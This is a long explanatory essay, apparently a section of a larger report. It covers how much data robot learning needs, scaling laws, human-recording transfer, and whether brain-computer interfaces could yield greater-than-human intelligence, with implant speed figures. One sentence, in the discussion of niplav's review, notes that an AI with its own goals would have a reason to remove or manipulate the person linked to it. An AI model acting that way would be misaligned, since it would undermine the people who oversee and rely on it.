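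Internet video is plentiful but contains no motor commands. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it unrelated to handling objects. He doesn't expect computer vision to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. Researchers can instead train a network to learn its own codes for the changes between video frames, and treat those codes as actions. NVIDIA reports that training this way on 181,000 unlabelled videos improved performance by about 6 per cent.

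First-person recordings avoid part of the problem by tracking the hands during filming. *EgoDex* (2025) contains 829 hours of video with the position of every finger joint, recorded as people did 194 tabletop tasks. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combined this with much larger and less precise collections to reach 20,854 hours. Other developers give people a hand-held gripper that resembles a robot's and tracks its own movement. Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours this way in homes, shops, factories and offices, and an AI model labelled them all in about two weeks.

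Generalist reported 270,000 hours of training data in November 2025, with 10,000 more added each week (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*). By April 2026 it had more than half a million hours, mostly from cheap wearable devices. Generalist says that people work at natural speed with these devices but slowly when steering a robot, because of delays, poor views and the inability to feel force. The main defects of this data are that human hands and arms move differently from a robot's and, as Brooks objected, that video doesn't capture touch.

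Robots already in commercial use can collect data on handling real objects with a robot's body. But most industrial robots repeat the same weld or paint the same spot all day, and their owners save little of the data. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort widely varied packages. In four years, they gathered 22 robot-years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages. That equals five or six machines running nonstop, at about seven seconds a package. Ambi also used the data to help its robots learn to stack packages, but the data doesn't cover tasks such as laundry or cooking.

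| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated set known to Goldberg, August 2025 | About 9,000 | 1 | Teleoperated robots |
| Ambi Robotics, January 2025 | About 193,000 | 22 | Robots sorting packages |
| Zheng and colleagues, February 2026 | 20,854 | 2.4 | First-person video |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | Devices worn by people |
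| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Over 100,000 | 11 | Hand-held grippers |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | Over 1 million | 114 | First-person video |

At its stated rate of about 50,000 hours a day, Figure would add 2,100 years of data every year and reach 100,000 years in under 50 years. Data from robots themselves is much scarcer. Xiaomi used about 7,200 hours (ten months) of its own robot data to adapt its model from hand-held grippers to robots.

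Generalist said in November 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". A year later, Oana Jinga, whose company Dexory makes warehouse-scanning robots and sells the data they collect, told Lichtenberg that the industry still didn't have enough data. Both have a commercial interest in the answer. A better test is whether robots keep improving as developers add data.

### Do robots keep improving with more data?

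A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's performance changes with more data, a larger network or more computing power. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes looked for one in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They taught robots to pour water and to place a computer mouse on its pad, using demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers. They then tested the robots in places and on objects absent from the training data, running more than 15,000 trials across the whole study.

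Let *Y* be the robot's shortfall, meaning 1 minus its score, and *X* the number of training places, objects, or pairs of a place and an object. The results roughly followed a power law:

*Y* = *βX*^*α*

The constants *β* and *α* come from the experiments, which tested values of *X* from 1 to 32. Because *α* is negative, the shortfall shrinks as *X* grows.

Variety in the demonstrations mattered far more than repetition. Beyond about 50 demonstrations for each pair, adding more made little difference. With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations of each, robots succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in new places. The same method worked for folding towels and unplugging chargers, and four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon.

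High reliability seems to require much more data. The mouse robot scored 0.93 after training on 32 pairs, and the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191. Those two points imply that *α* is about −0.53, so halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many pairs. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 would take about 80 times as many, or some 95,000 pairs for a single simple task. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the six points used to fit the line, which were too few for the researchers to tell whether the shortfall would eventually stop shrinking.

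Later experiments varied the hours of data instead. Zheng and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, then gave each one a small number of robot demonstrations. The tasks included using tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. They also measured how well each model predicted hand movements in videos it had not seen, and fitted this formula to the error *L*:

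*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(*D*)

The paper defines *D* as hours of video, which can't be right because the formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested. The error would still reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend must flatten before then. Figure could collect that much video in two months at its stated rate, so the industry may soon find out where the flattening begins.

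Xiaomi's results already show smaller gains as the data grows. The company tested robots on four familiar chores, such as storing shoes and packing bags, in unfamiliar places. Without training on the gripper recordings, the robots succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Training on 2,500 hours of recordings raised this to 53 per cent, and 20,000 hours raised it to 75 per cent. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added only 6 points. A larger model did slightly better, at 79 per cent. Xiaomi had five times as much data available but did not have enough computing power to repeat the comparison with all of it.

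In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), performance also rose with each increase in human recordings, from zero to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed fixed. These experiments can't separate the effect of more hours from that of more variety, because a larger sample of the same collection probably also includes more places and tasks. Generalist compared eight training sets and concluded that quality and diversity mattered more than volume.

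The choice of measure may matter too. Zheng and colleagues found that prediction error closely tracked success on real robots, whereas the Tsinghua team found that it often didn't. Some companies' scaling laws, including Generalist's, predict only this error, and a steady fall in it doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete more tasks.

Few of these laws have been properly tested on their predictions. *RoboJEPA* (2026) is an exception, though it concerns training compute rather than the amount of data. It fitted several formulas to world models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. A standard power law's predictions were off by two to three times as much as those of a formula whose exponent changed with scale. A data law extended from 32 places to 1,000 could be wrong in the same way.

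Most of these studies also measure success in new places and on new objects, but not on new tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) adds that scaling for breadth is largely separate from scaling for precision, so a robot could learn to work in any kitchen without getting better at threading a needle. Xiaomi's simulated kitchen tests suggest how much harder new tasks are. Its model succeeded at 80 per cent of simple tasks and 57 per cent of multi-step tasks that it had trained on, but at only 32 per cent of multi-step tasks that it hadn't. The 32 per cent was still about twice the best earlier result.

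### Learning from recordings of people

Recordings of people are now the largest source of data, so it matters a lot whether robots can learn from them. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested this with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the study that included the egg-sorting experiment. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four chores, mixed these recordings equally with robot recordings of similar chores, and tested the robot on something shown only in the human recordings.

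| Chore | What only people had shown | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The percentages measure full success for the first two chores, objects placed correctly for the third and sorting accuracy for the fourth.

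Kareer and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on different fractions of the company's combinations of places and tasks. The human recordings did not help models that had seen none or a quarter of the combinations. They greatly helped models that had seen three quarters or more, and helped even more when those models had also trained on other kinds of robot. The researchers also found that models with little robot training had quite separate internal representations of people and robots, while in the broadly trained models these representations overlapped.

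Human recordings were nearly as useful as the robot's own data for the eggs and the dresser, but much less useful for clearing a table, where they helped about as much as data from a different robot arm. People had also made the recordings specifically for training, repeating each chore and keeping their hands in view. The cameras still couldn't reliably show how far a hand had closed, so the model had to learn from robot data when to open and close its gripper.

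Generalist's results seem to contradict the claim that robots need broad training on robot data. Its GEN-1 model used no robot data in its general training, then learned each new task from about an hour of robot data. On a set of simple jobs, such as folding boxes and packing phones, it averaged 99 per cent success. The company's previous model averaged 64 per cent, and models without general training averaged 19 per cent. Generalist improved both its data and its methods between the two models, so the larger data set can't account for all of the gain.

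The difference may come from how each company used the recordings. Kareer and colleagues added a few hours of human data near the end of training, whereas Generalist started with half a million hours. Some of Generalist's recordings also come from hand-held grippers, which move much more like a robot than bare hands do. Zheng and colleagues combined a large collection of recordings with a small one made up of 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a robot doing similar tasks in matching scenes. Their robot could then fold a shirt with 88 per cent success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It failed when either collection was left out.

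The amount of robot data needed for each task may keep falling. Generalist's newer GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at ten short tasks after one demonstration of each, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Five minutes of data for each task and a little training raised this to 83 per cent. If every chore needed one hour of robot data, 10,000 chores would need 10,000 hours, slightly more than Goldberg's single robot-year. But Generalist says GEN-1 didn't reach 99 per cent on every task it tried, and the tasks GEN-1.5 learned were short and simple. Cooking a meal might need far more than an hour of data.

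### More data or more engineering?

In May 2025, at a robotics conference in Atlanta, six roboticists debated whether data would solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents their arguments, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes them.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for training robots on data. Rus said nobody can derive tasks such as folding laundry from the laws of physics, so robots have to learn them from experience. Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As its training covered more tasks, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program.

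Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Billard argued that real-world data is too scarce, and physical tasks too varied, for robotics to copy the success of language models. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", a serious risk for a machine that works near people. Animesh Garg argued for combining the two approaches.

Goldberg, who moderated, accepts that learning from data will eventually win, but he recommends starting with conventional engineering, such as geometric calculations that plan an arm's path, to make a robot reliable enough for customers to buy. The robot can then earn money while collecting data that improves it and helps it learn related skills. Engineers can also test and repair each part of such a system separately, which is difficult with one large network.

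The best reply from the data side is that the data working robots collect is too repetitive. The Tsinghua experiments suggest that data from a new home or object adds a lot, while data from the hundred-millionth package adds very little. People wearing recording devices can collect data in thousands of places before any robot is good enough to sell. In November 2025, Generalist was collecting about 59 years of data a year, more than ten times Ambi's average, from a far wider range of activities. Goldberg did not list such recordings among his ways to close the gap, but they have since become the fastest-growing one.

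Goldberg's side has a good answer on reliability. If each halving of errors takes nearly four times as many places, getting from 99 to 99.9 per cent by collecting more recordings would be very expensive. Recordings of people also leave out a robot's own mistakes, which working robots record every day. Besides recordings, Generalist credits GEN-1's performance partly to reinforcement learning, human guidance and improved control software, and it did not report how well the model would work without these additions.

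## Could linking brains to computers produce greater-than-human intelligence?

Brain-computer interfaces start with an intelligence that already exists, so they don't need the training data that robots lack. Advocates expect that linking people's brains to computers will make them more intelligent than any unaided person, and perhaps let them keep pace with AI as it improves. Much of their case rests on the belief that slow communication is what holds people back.

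### From Vinge to Merge Labs

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought it might come from interfaces that linked people to computers so closely that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. He called this approach intelligence amplification, and suspected it would be easier than AI because engineers could add to a working mind without knowing how to build one. One of his proposals was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

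Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, says that people have "a bandwidth problem" and that communicating through fingers is "just too slow" (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). He hopes a faster link would make AI feel like part of its user, a "tertiary layer" on top of the limbic system and the cortex. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav, 2021), a review of the case for merging, quotes the writer Tim Urban's account of this idea, in which the user would feel that the AI's solution to a problem was their own.

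Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, used a much looser definition of a merge in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains or "become really close friends with a chatbot", which needs no brain interface. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict.

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders announced Merge Labs, which had raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives Merge Labs' mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, co-founder Alex Blania says a device to help people understand and create more is as important as AGI. The company plans to start with patients, and its founders expect that the technology used to restore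 lost abilities will later add new ones.

In a 2024 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism*, the AI entrepreneur Trent McConaghy predicted that AI would far surpass people within three to ten years. To keep pace, he proposed linking each person's brain to a computer that starts with perhaps a tenth of the brain's processing power, so that the person can control it. Constant feedback from the brain would train the computer to share the person's goals. The computer's power would then grow to match the brain's and eventually exceed it a thousandfold. McConaghy hopes that the computer would carry on as the same person after the body died.

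McConaghy wants a fast link because he believes he thinks much faster than he can speak. If he is wrong, a faster link would give the computer little extra information.

### Bostrom's objections and the replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. One of his reasons was that surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Severely disabled people might accept such risks, but healthy people would want a very large benefit in return.

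Merge Labs hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue by combining ultrasound with proteins that make neural activity easier to detect. Most of this technology did not exist in usable form when the company launched, and the proteins would probably require gene therapy. Surgical risk is a reason to expect few volunteers, but it doesn't limit how intelligent they could become.

Bostrom also argued that a healthy person can already get most of the benefits by using an ordinary computer with their eyes and hands. The natural reply is that convenience matters, since people look up far more on a phone than they did when they had to walk to a desk. An interface that worked at the speed of thought might have a similar effect. niplav lists other possible benefits, including a more reliable memory and the ability to hold about 11 items in mind instead of 7.

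So far, ordinary devices are mostly more convenient. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 or 6 bits a second for the mouse and less than 0.5 for the brain interface, which needs no surgery. Jim Rutt, McConaghy's host, doubted that he would wear a device on his face to send slow messages when he could take out his phone. He thought a new device would have to be about five times better for people to adopt it.

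A deeper objection is that the brain itself limits how fast people think. Bostrom noted that the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second. Sending more data would help little unless engineers also improved the parts that interpret it, which make up nearly the whole brain. An artificial replacement for all those parts would itself be a general AI, and would not need to be connected to a brain.

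Shulman (2023) agrees that the bottleneck is human thinking speed. He adds that large improvements look difficult in adults, because many differences in mental ability arise during early brain development.

The neurologist Mijail Serruya makes a related argument in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* by comparing species. He points out that bonobos and people have similar eyes, ears and hands, and so take in and send out information at similar rates. People are more intelligent because their brains have a different internal structure, so "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." This is good evidence that bandwidth doesn't explain human intelligence. It is weaker evidence about people who use AI, because a person can ask a computer for a proof and judge the answer, which a bonobo can't do.

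Some proposals try to meet this objection by adding thinking capacity instead of bandwidth. Serruya suggests an artificial counterpart to the brain's circuits that would develop alongside the brain. *Be the AGI you want to see in the world* proposes connecting electrodes to an artificial neural network and training it to predict the brain's activity and write activity back to the brain. The network would gradually take over some of the thinking. The proposal's proponents say they aren't neuroscientists and call the idea highly speculative. Bostrom's point also applies to it, since the more thinking the network does, the closer its builders have come to making an AI that could work alone.

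Bostrom's remaining objection is that thoughts are harder to copy than files. Computers can exchange files because they use the same formats, but each brain represents concepts in its own way, depending on that person's experience. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, extends this argument to skills. A pattern of activity from one pianist's brain would be useful to another only if it also suited the second pianist's hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes.

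McConaghy answers that brains can learn new codes. He says skilled telegraph operators heard Morse code almost as if it were speech. He suggests sending someone text together with the writer's brain signals, so that the recipient gradually learns to understand the signals directly. That might work, but learning a code takes long practice, and language already gives people a shared format. A new code would be worth learning only if it carried ideas faster than speech.

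### Why people seem to live at 10 bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated how quickly people turn information into action. Their simplest example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. With 5 characters to a word and about 1 bit of information in each character, the rate is:

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among 32 equally likely keys would take 5 bits, but English text is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit on average. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when the letters are random.

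Slow fingers don't seem to explain the result. Speech at 160 words a minute conveys only about 13 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, and spent slightly longer solving it. If hands were the main limit, competitors would probably spend far longer solving the cube than studying it.

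| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in roughly 10⁹ bits a second, about 100 million times the rate at which people act. They base this on the eye, where a single cone cell can transmit about 270 bits a second and the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

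The exact figure depends on the task and on assumptions about how predictable the material is, which is one reason the rates for speech range from 13 to 39 bits a second. A better interface could also help someone who communicates slowly. A person typing 40 words a minute sends about 3.3 bits a second, so reaching 10 would triple their output. But dictation can do the same, and even 50 bits a second would be only five times the expert typist's rate.

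All these tests measure what people do or report, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches behaviour. Jiang considers this an open question. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador says in *Scientific American* that neural engineering may never be able to overcome the speed limit on conscious thought. Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes, such as those involved in walking, might run much faster (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Even if they do, a fast process for keeping one's balance is unlikely to help with a mathematical proof.

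A low information rate also matters less than it might seem. Ten bits can pick one option out of 1,024, and a one-sentence instruction can give an AI system a day's work. Sending that sentence takes far less time than deciding what to ask for and checking the result.

### The reply from an implant company

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle argues that a slow stream of decisions can still require a fast recording device. A speed camera must take a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate, and a decoder may likewise need signals from a great many neurons to work out one intended word. Angle runs Paradromics, which makes implants designed to carry large amounts of data, and so has a commercial interest in showing that people need them.

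Angle also argues that completing a task is different from experiencing it. In a made-up carnival game, the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a picture of a cat and into the right hoop for a picture of a dog. Each picture requires only a one-bit decision, so a paralyzed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss most of the fun. This is a strong reason to build better implants for patients, many of whom want to move and see again rather than receive help from a machine.

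Angle acknowledges that the estimate seems to overturn stories about exceeding human limits through brain interfaces, because the body can handle far more information than the mind uses. He suggests that thinking may be the best candidate for replacement.

The company's shorter version, Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, goes further and says that people could not manage ordinary tasks at 10 bits a second. It calculates that recording 14 groups of joints, each in one of 10 positions, 10 times a second takes about 465 bits a second. That figure measures the data needed to describe a moving body if every joint moves independently, not the number of choices a person makes. Someone crossing a room chooses where to go, while practised routines, reflexes and the mechanics of the body determine most of the joint movements.

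Jiang expects better interfaces to bring real gains at first and then much smaller ones. A decoder can save time by predicting words and correcting errors. But the brain also prepares words that a person decides not to say, and it reacts to things the person is only reading, so the user must choose which decoded words to send. As a device picks up more of these words, the user has more to check, and can check them only as fast as they can think.

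### A fast computer with a slow partner

Suppose a task takes ten hours, and one of those hours requires a person to set the goal, make choices and check the work. Even if an infinitely fast computer did the other nine hours of work instantly, the task would still take an hour, so it would be only ten times as fast.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If *h* is the share of the original time that depends on the person, and the computer does the rest *s* times as fast, then:

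speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/*h*, which is 10 when *h* is 0.1.

A brain-computer interface can save only the time a person spends communicating with the computer. If someone spends 12 minutes of an hour typing and reading and the other 48 thinking, a perfect interface saves 12 minutes. Letting the computer make more of the decisions can save much more time.

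| Change | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely fast computer, ordinary keyboard | 60 minutes | 10 times |
| Same computer, perfect brain interface | 48 minutes | 12.5 times |
| Ordinary keyboard, computer takes over half of the person's work | 30 minutes | 20 times |
| Ordinary keyboard, computer takes over nine tenths of it | 6 minutes | 100 times |

The 12-minute figure is an assumption, but the pattern holds whenever people spend more time thinking than communicating. To get faster results, people who hope to keep pace with AI this way have a reason to let the computer make more decisions, but each decision they hand over reduces the human's role in the partnership.

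niplav reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction, and a person with a keyboard can already do nearly everything that a person with an implant could do. If an interface makes people twice as effective at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. When AI is better than people at most parts of a task, the person becomes the bottleneck, and systems without people may win.

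The review was mainly about safety, and niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI alignment, found no clear explanation of how merging would work. An AI with its own goals would also have a reason to remove or manipulate the person connected to it. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued research on interfaces about 1.5 times as highly as before but still did not think interfaces were a serious way to make AI safe.

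On The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy conceded that a computer held back by its link to a brain might fall behind AI without that constraint. He hopes that people will stay competitive because they start out controlling money, factories and other resources, but they would have that advantage without an implant.

### When does a person improve a strong AI system?

If joining a person to an AI system produces a better mind, the pair should outperform the AI alone. By Rutt's account, the partnership Vinge hoped for worked in chess for a while and then stopped being useful. Rutt recalls that for about 18 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of people and computers could beat any chess program playing alone, though he cites no match records. He adds that programs have since become far stronger than any human player.

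*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so nearly all of them used AI much weaker than the systems of late 2026.

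Later medical studies help explain what goes wrong. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources, but not measurably higher than GPT-4 alone.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) found that members of the public using language models did much worse than the models alone. Given a full description of a medical scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. The researchers gave the same scenarios to nearly 1,300 people, randomly assigned to use either a language model or a source of their own choice. Those using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than those using other sources.

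People often left out important symptoms because they did not know which ones mattered, and they sometimes failed to pick out the right suggestion. Communication was a bottleneck here, but its speed was not the problem. Better questions from the models could fix much of this through an ordinary screen.

People do help when they know something the AI doesn't. McConaghy's first company wrote software that designed circuits, and human designers rejected many of the results because of practical constraints missing from the simulator. But such help may be temporary, because the AI can learn what the person knows. Physical Intelligence's robot needed a person to coach it through loading an air fryer only until the company trained the robot's planning model on the coach's instructions.

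### Joined minds or faster researchers?

The claim that a person and a computer joined together would be the advanced intelligence is weak. For the pair to stay ahead of AI working alone, the person must keep contributing something that the AI can't learn and that is worth the delay of waiting for a human. People may contribute values, permission and responsibility for a long time, and there are good reasons to want them to. Those contributions affect what the system does and who controls it, but they don't make it more intelligent.

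It is more plausible that better-equipped researchers will build AI sooner. They would only need to work faster than before, even if the AI they use could do some of the work better alone. Licklider spent 85 per cent of his thinking time on preparation. Removing all of it would have made him nearly seven times as fast, and ordinary computers have since removed much of it.

Gains from newer tools are harder to measure than users think. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 study by the research group METR, reports on 16 experienced programmers who were timed on 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. In a follow-up in February 2026, METR thought AI was probably saving such programmers time, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably,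 partly because many were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI.

A brain interface would contribute only a small part of any such gain. If a researcher spends 5 per cent of the day typing or dictating instructions, a perfect interface would let that person do about 5 per cent more work. A researcher who cannot type or speak because of paralysis could gain far more, because the interface would replace a much slower way of communicating.

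## What limits how much information a brain interface can carry?

People who can't speak or move have the most to gain from a brain interface, and nearly all the human measurements come from them. The longest record of home use for speech is in Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. It follows a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Before surgery he managed 6.8 words a minute through people who had learned to interpret his speech, and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. With the implant he averaged 56 words a minute over nearly two years and kept a full-time job.

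### From a neuron to a spoken word

When a neuron fires, the voltage inside it jumps by about 100 millivolts for roughly a thousandth of a second. An electrode just outside the cell picks up this jump, called a spike, at about a thousandth of its size. If the electrode is much more than a tenth of a millimetre away, the spike is too small to distinguish from the background noise. An electrode therefore has to be inside the brain to detect single neurons, and it can detect only a few of them.

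The man's implant turns attempted speech into words in six steps.

1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, pick up voltages in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech.
2. Electronics amplify the signals, measure each one 30,000 times a second and remove noise that the electrodes in an array share.
3. A program counts probable spikes at each electrode and measures the strength of the signal, which gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
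4. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of 39 English speech sounds he is trying to make, if any.
5. Language models find the most likely sentence, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words.
6. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read them out.

Each second, the electrodes produce about 7.7 million measurements, the third step reduces these to 25,600 numbers, and the output is about one word. Two other decoders turn imagined hand movements into cursor movements and clicks.

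A decoder that waits longer has more evidence, so its speed is hard to judge without knowing the delay. The man saw words appear as he spoke, but the final version of a sentence took a median of 1.8 seconds after he finished, and the language models accounted for most of that delay.

### How researchers score a cursor

For tasks in which a person selects targets on a screen, the usual measure is:

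bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct − incorrect) / seconds

*N* is the number of targets. The formula subtracts one because a keyboard needs a delete key, which corrects messages without adding to them. Each wrong selection cancels a right one because the user has to make another selection to undo it.

Suppose a person selects targets on a 35-by-35 grid of 1,225 squares and makes 55 correct choices and 5 incorrect ones in a minute. Subtracting the errors leaves a net score of 50 choices. Each counts as log₂(1,224), or 10.26 bits, so the rate is 10.26 × 50 / 60, or about 8.5 bits a second.

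The result depends heavily on the task. On a grid of 14 by 14 small squares, the man with ALS scored 2.90 bits a second with his implant and 0.80 with an eye tracker. On a grid of 6 by 6 larger squares, he did better with the eye tracker, which needs no surgery, scoring 2.59 compared with 1.67 with the implant.

The formula also treats every target as equally likely, which inflates scores for text. Someone who makes 110 keystrokes a minute on a 30-key keyboard and gets a tenth of them wrong scores about 7 bits a second. But English text carries only about 1 bit per character, the figure Zheng and Meister used for expert typists. At that rate, even 110 correct characters a minute carry only about 1.8 bits a second.

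### Cursor control, typing and speech

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. According to Antipov's *A brain record* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that one participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits a second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits a second and counts 21 Neuralink participants in January, several of whom had already exceeded that range. The best implant users therefore seem to have caught up with typical mouse users. But laboratories use different tasks, so the difference between 11.32 bits a second and the 2.90 reached by the man with ALS is weak evidence of which implant is better.

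Typing has also become much faster. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (2017) reported that a woman with ALS typed freely at 24.4 correct characters a minute by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard. The system in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) decodes attempted finger movements instead. Two people used it, and the faster reached 110 characters (22 words) a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong.

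Practice accounted for much of that speed. Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, studied the faster typist, a man with a spinal cord injury and 384 electrodes. He couldn't move his fingers, so he typed by attempting gestures, three for each finger, which gave him 30 keys. Over seven sessions his average speed rose from 34 to 91 characters a minute. Throughout, the decoder's design stayed the same, and about 10 per cent of its characters were wrong before correction by a language model.

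Speech interfaces have improved more in accuracy than in speed. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported 62 words a minute in 2023, with about one word in four wrong. Another team reached 78 words a minute that year, but with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. By 2026 the man with ALS could repeat prompted sentences with one word in 125 wrong.

Decoding was less accurate in his everyday conversation. He rated 53.3 per cent of his 183,060 sentences as completely correct at the first attempt. The sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors were independent, about 94 per cent of the words were right. This estimate is rough because he often ran several sentences together and used an older decoder for most of the study. He could correct mistakes on the screen, and he rated 92 per cent of sentences as at least mostly right.

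Neuralink's first published speech result was faster and less accurate. Ifeng's *New breakthrough from Musk's brain-interface company Neuralink* (2026) reports that a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. Neuralink didn't specify the task, and prompted sentences are easier than conversation. Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for the trial, which is mainly meant to measure safety.

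Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first long-term user of its implant, a woman with a motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions and talked with her grandchildren by phone. The company quoted two sentences decoded without error but gave no overall speed or error rate.

| Human result | People | Electrodes | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Neuralink | 1 (best of a larger group) | 1,024 | 11.32 bits a second | Included in the score |
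| Cursor, man with ALS | 1 | 256 | 2.90 bits a second | Included in the score |
| Typing by attempted finger movement | 2 | 384 in the faster typist | 22 words a minute | 1.6% of words |
| Speech, man with ALS | 1 | 256 | 56 words a minute in daily use | 0.8% of prompted words |
| Speech, Neuralink | 1 | 1,024 | 75 words a minute | 5.8% of words |
| Speech, Paradromics | 1 | 421 | Not published | Not published |

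People speak at about 160 words a minute in conversation and type on a phone at 36, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Speech implants now produce words at a rate between the two.

Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, which the company says is 10 to 20 times the rates in Neuralink and academic trials. Paradromics obtained this figure before its human trial, by playing sounds to sheep and working out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. The test measures how much information the device can pick up, not how quickly a person can decide what to send.

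### Writing signals into the brain

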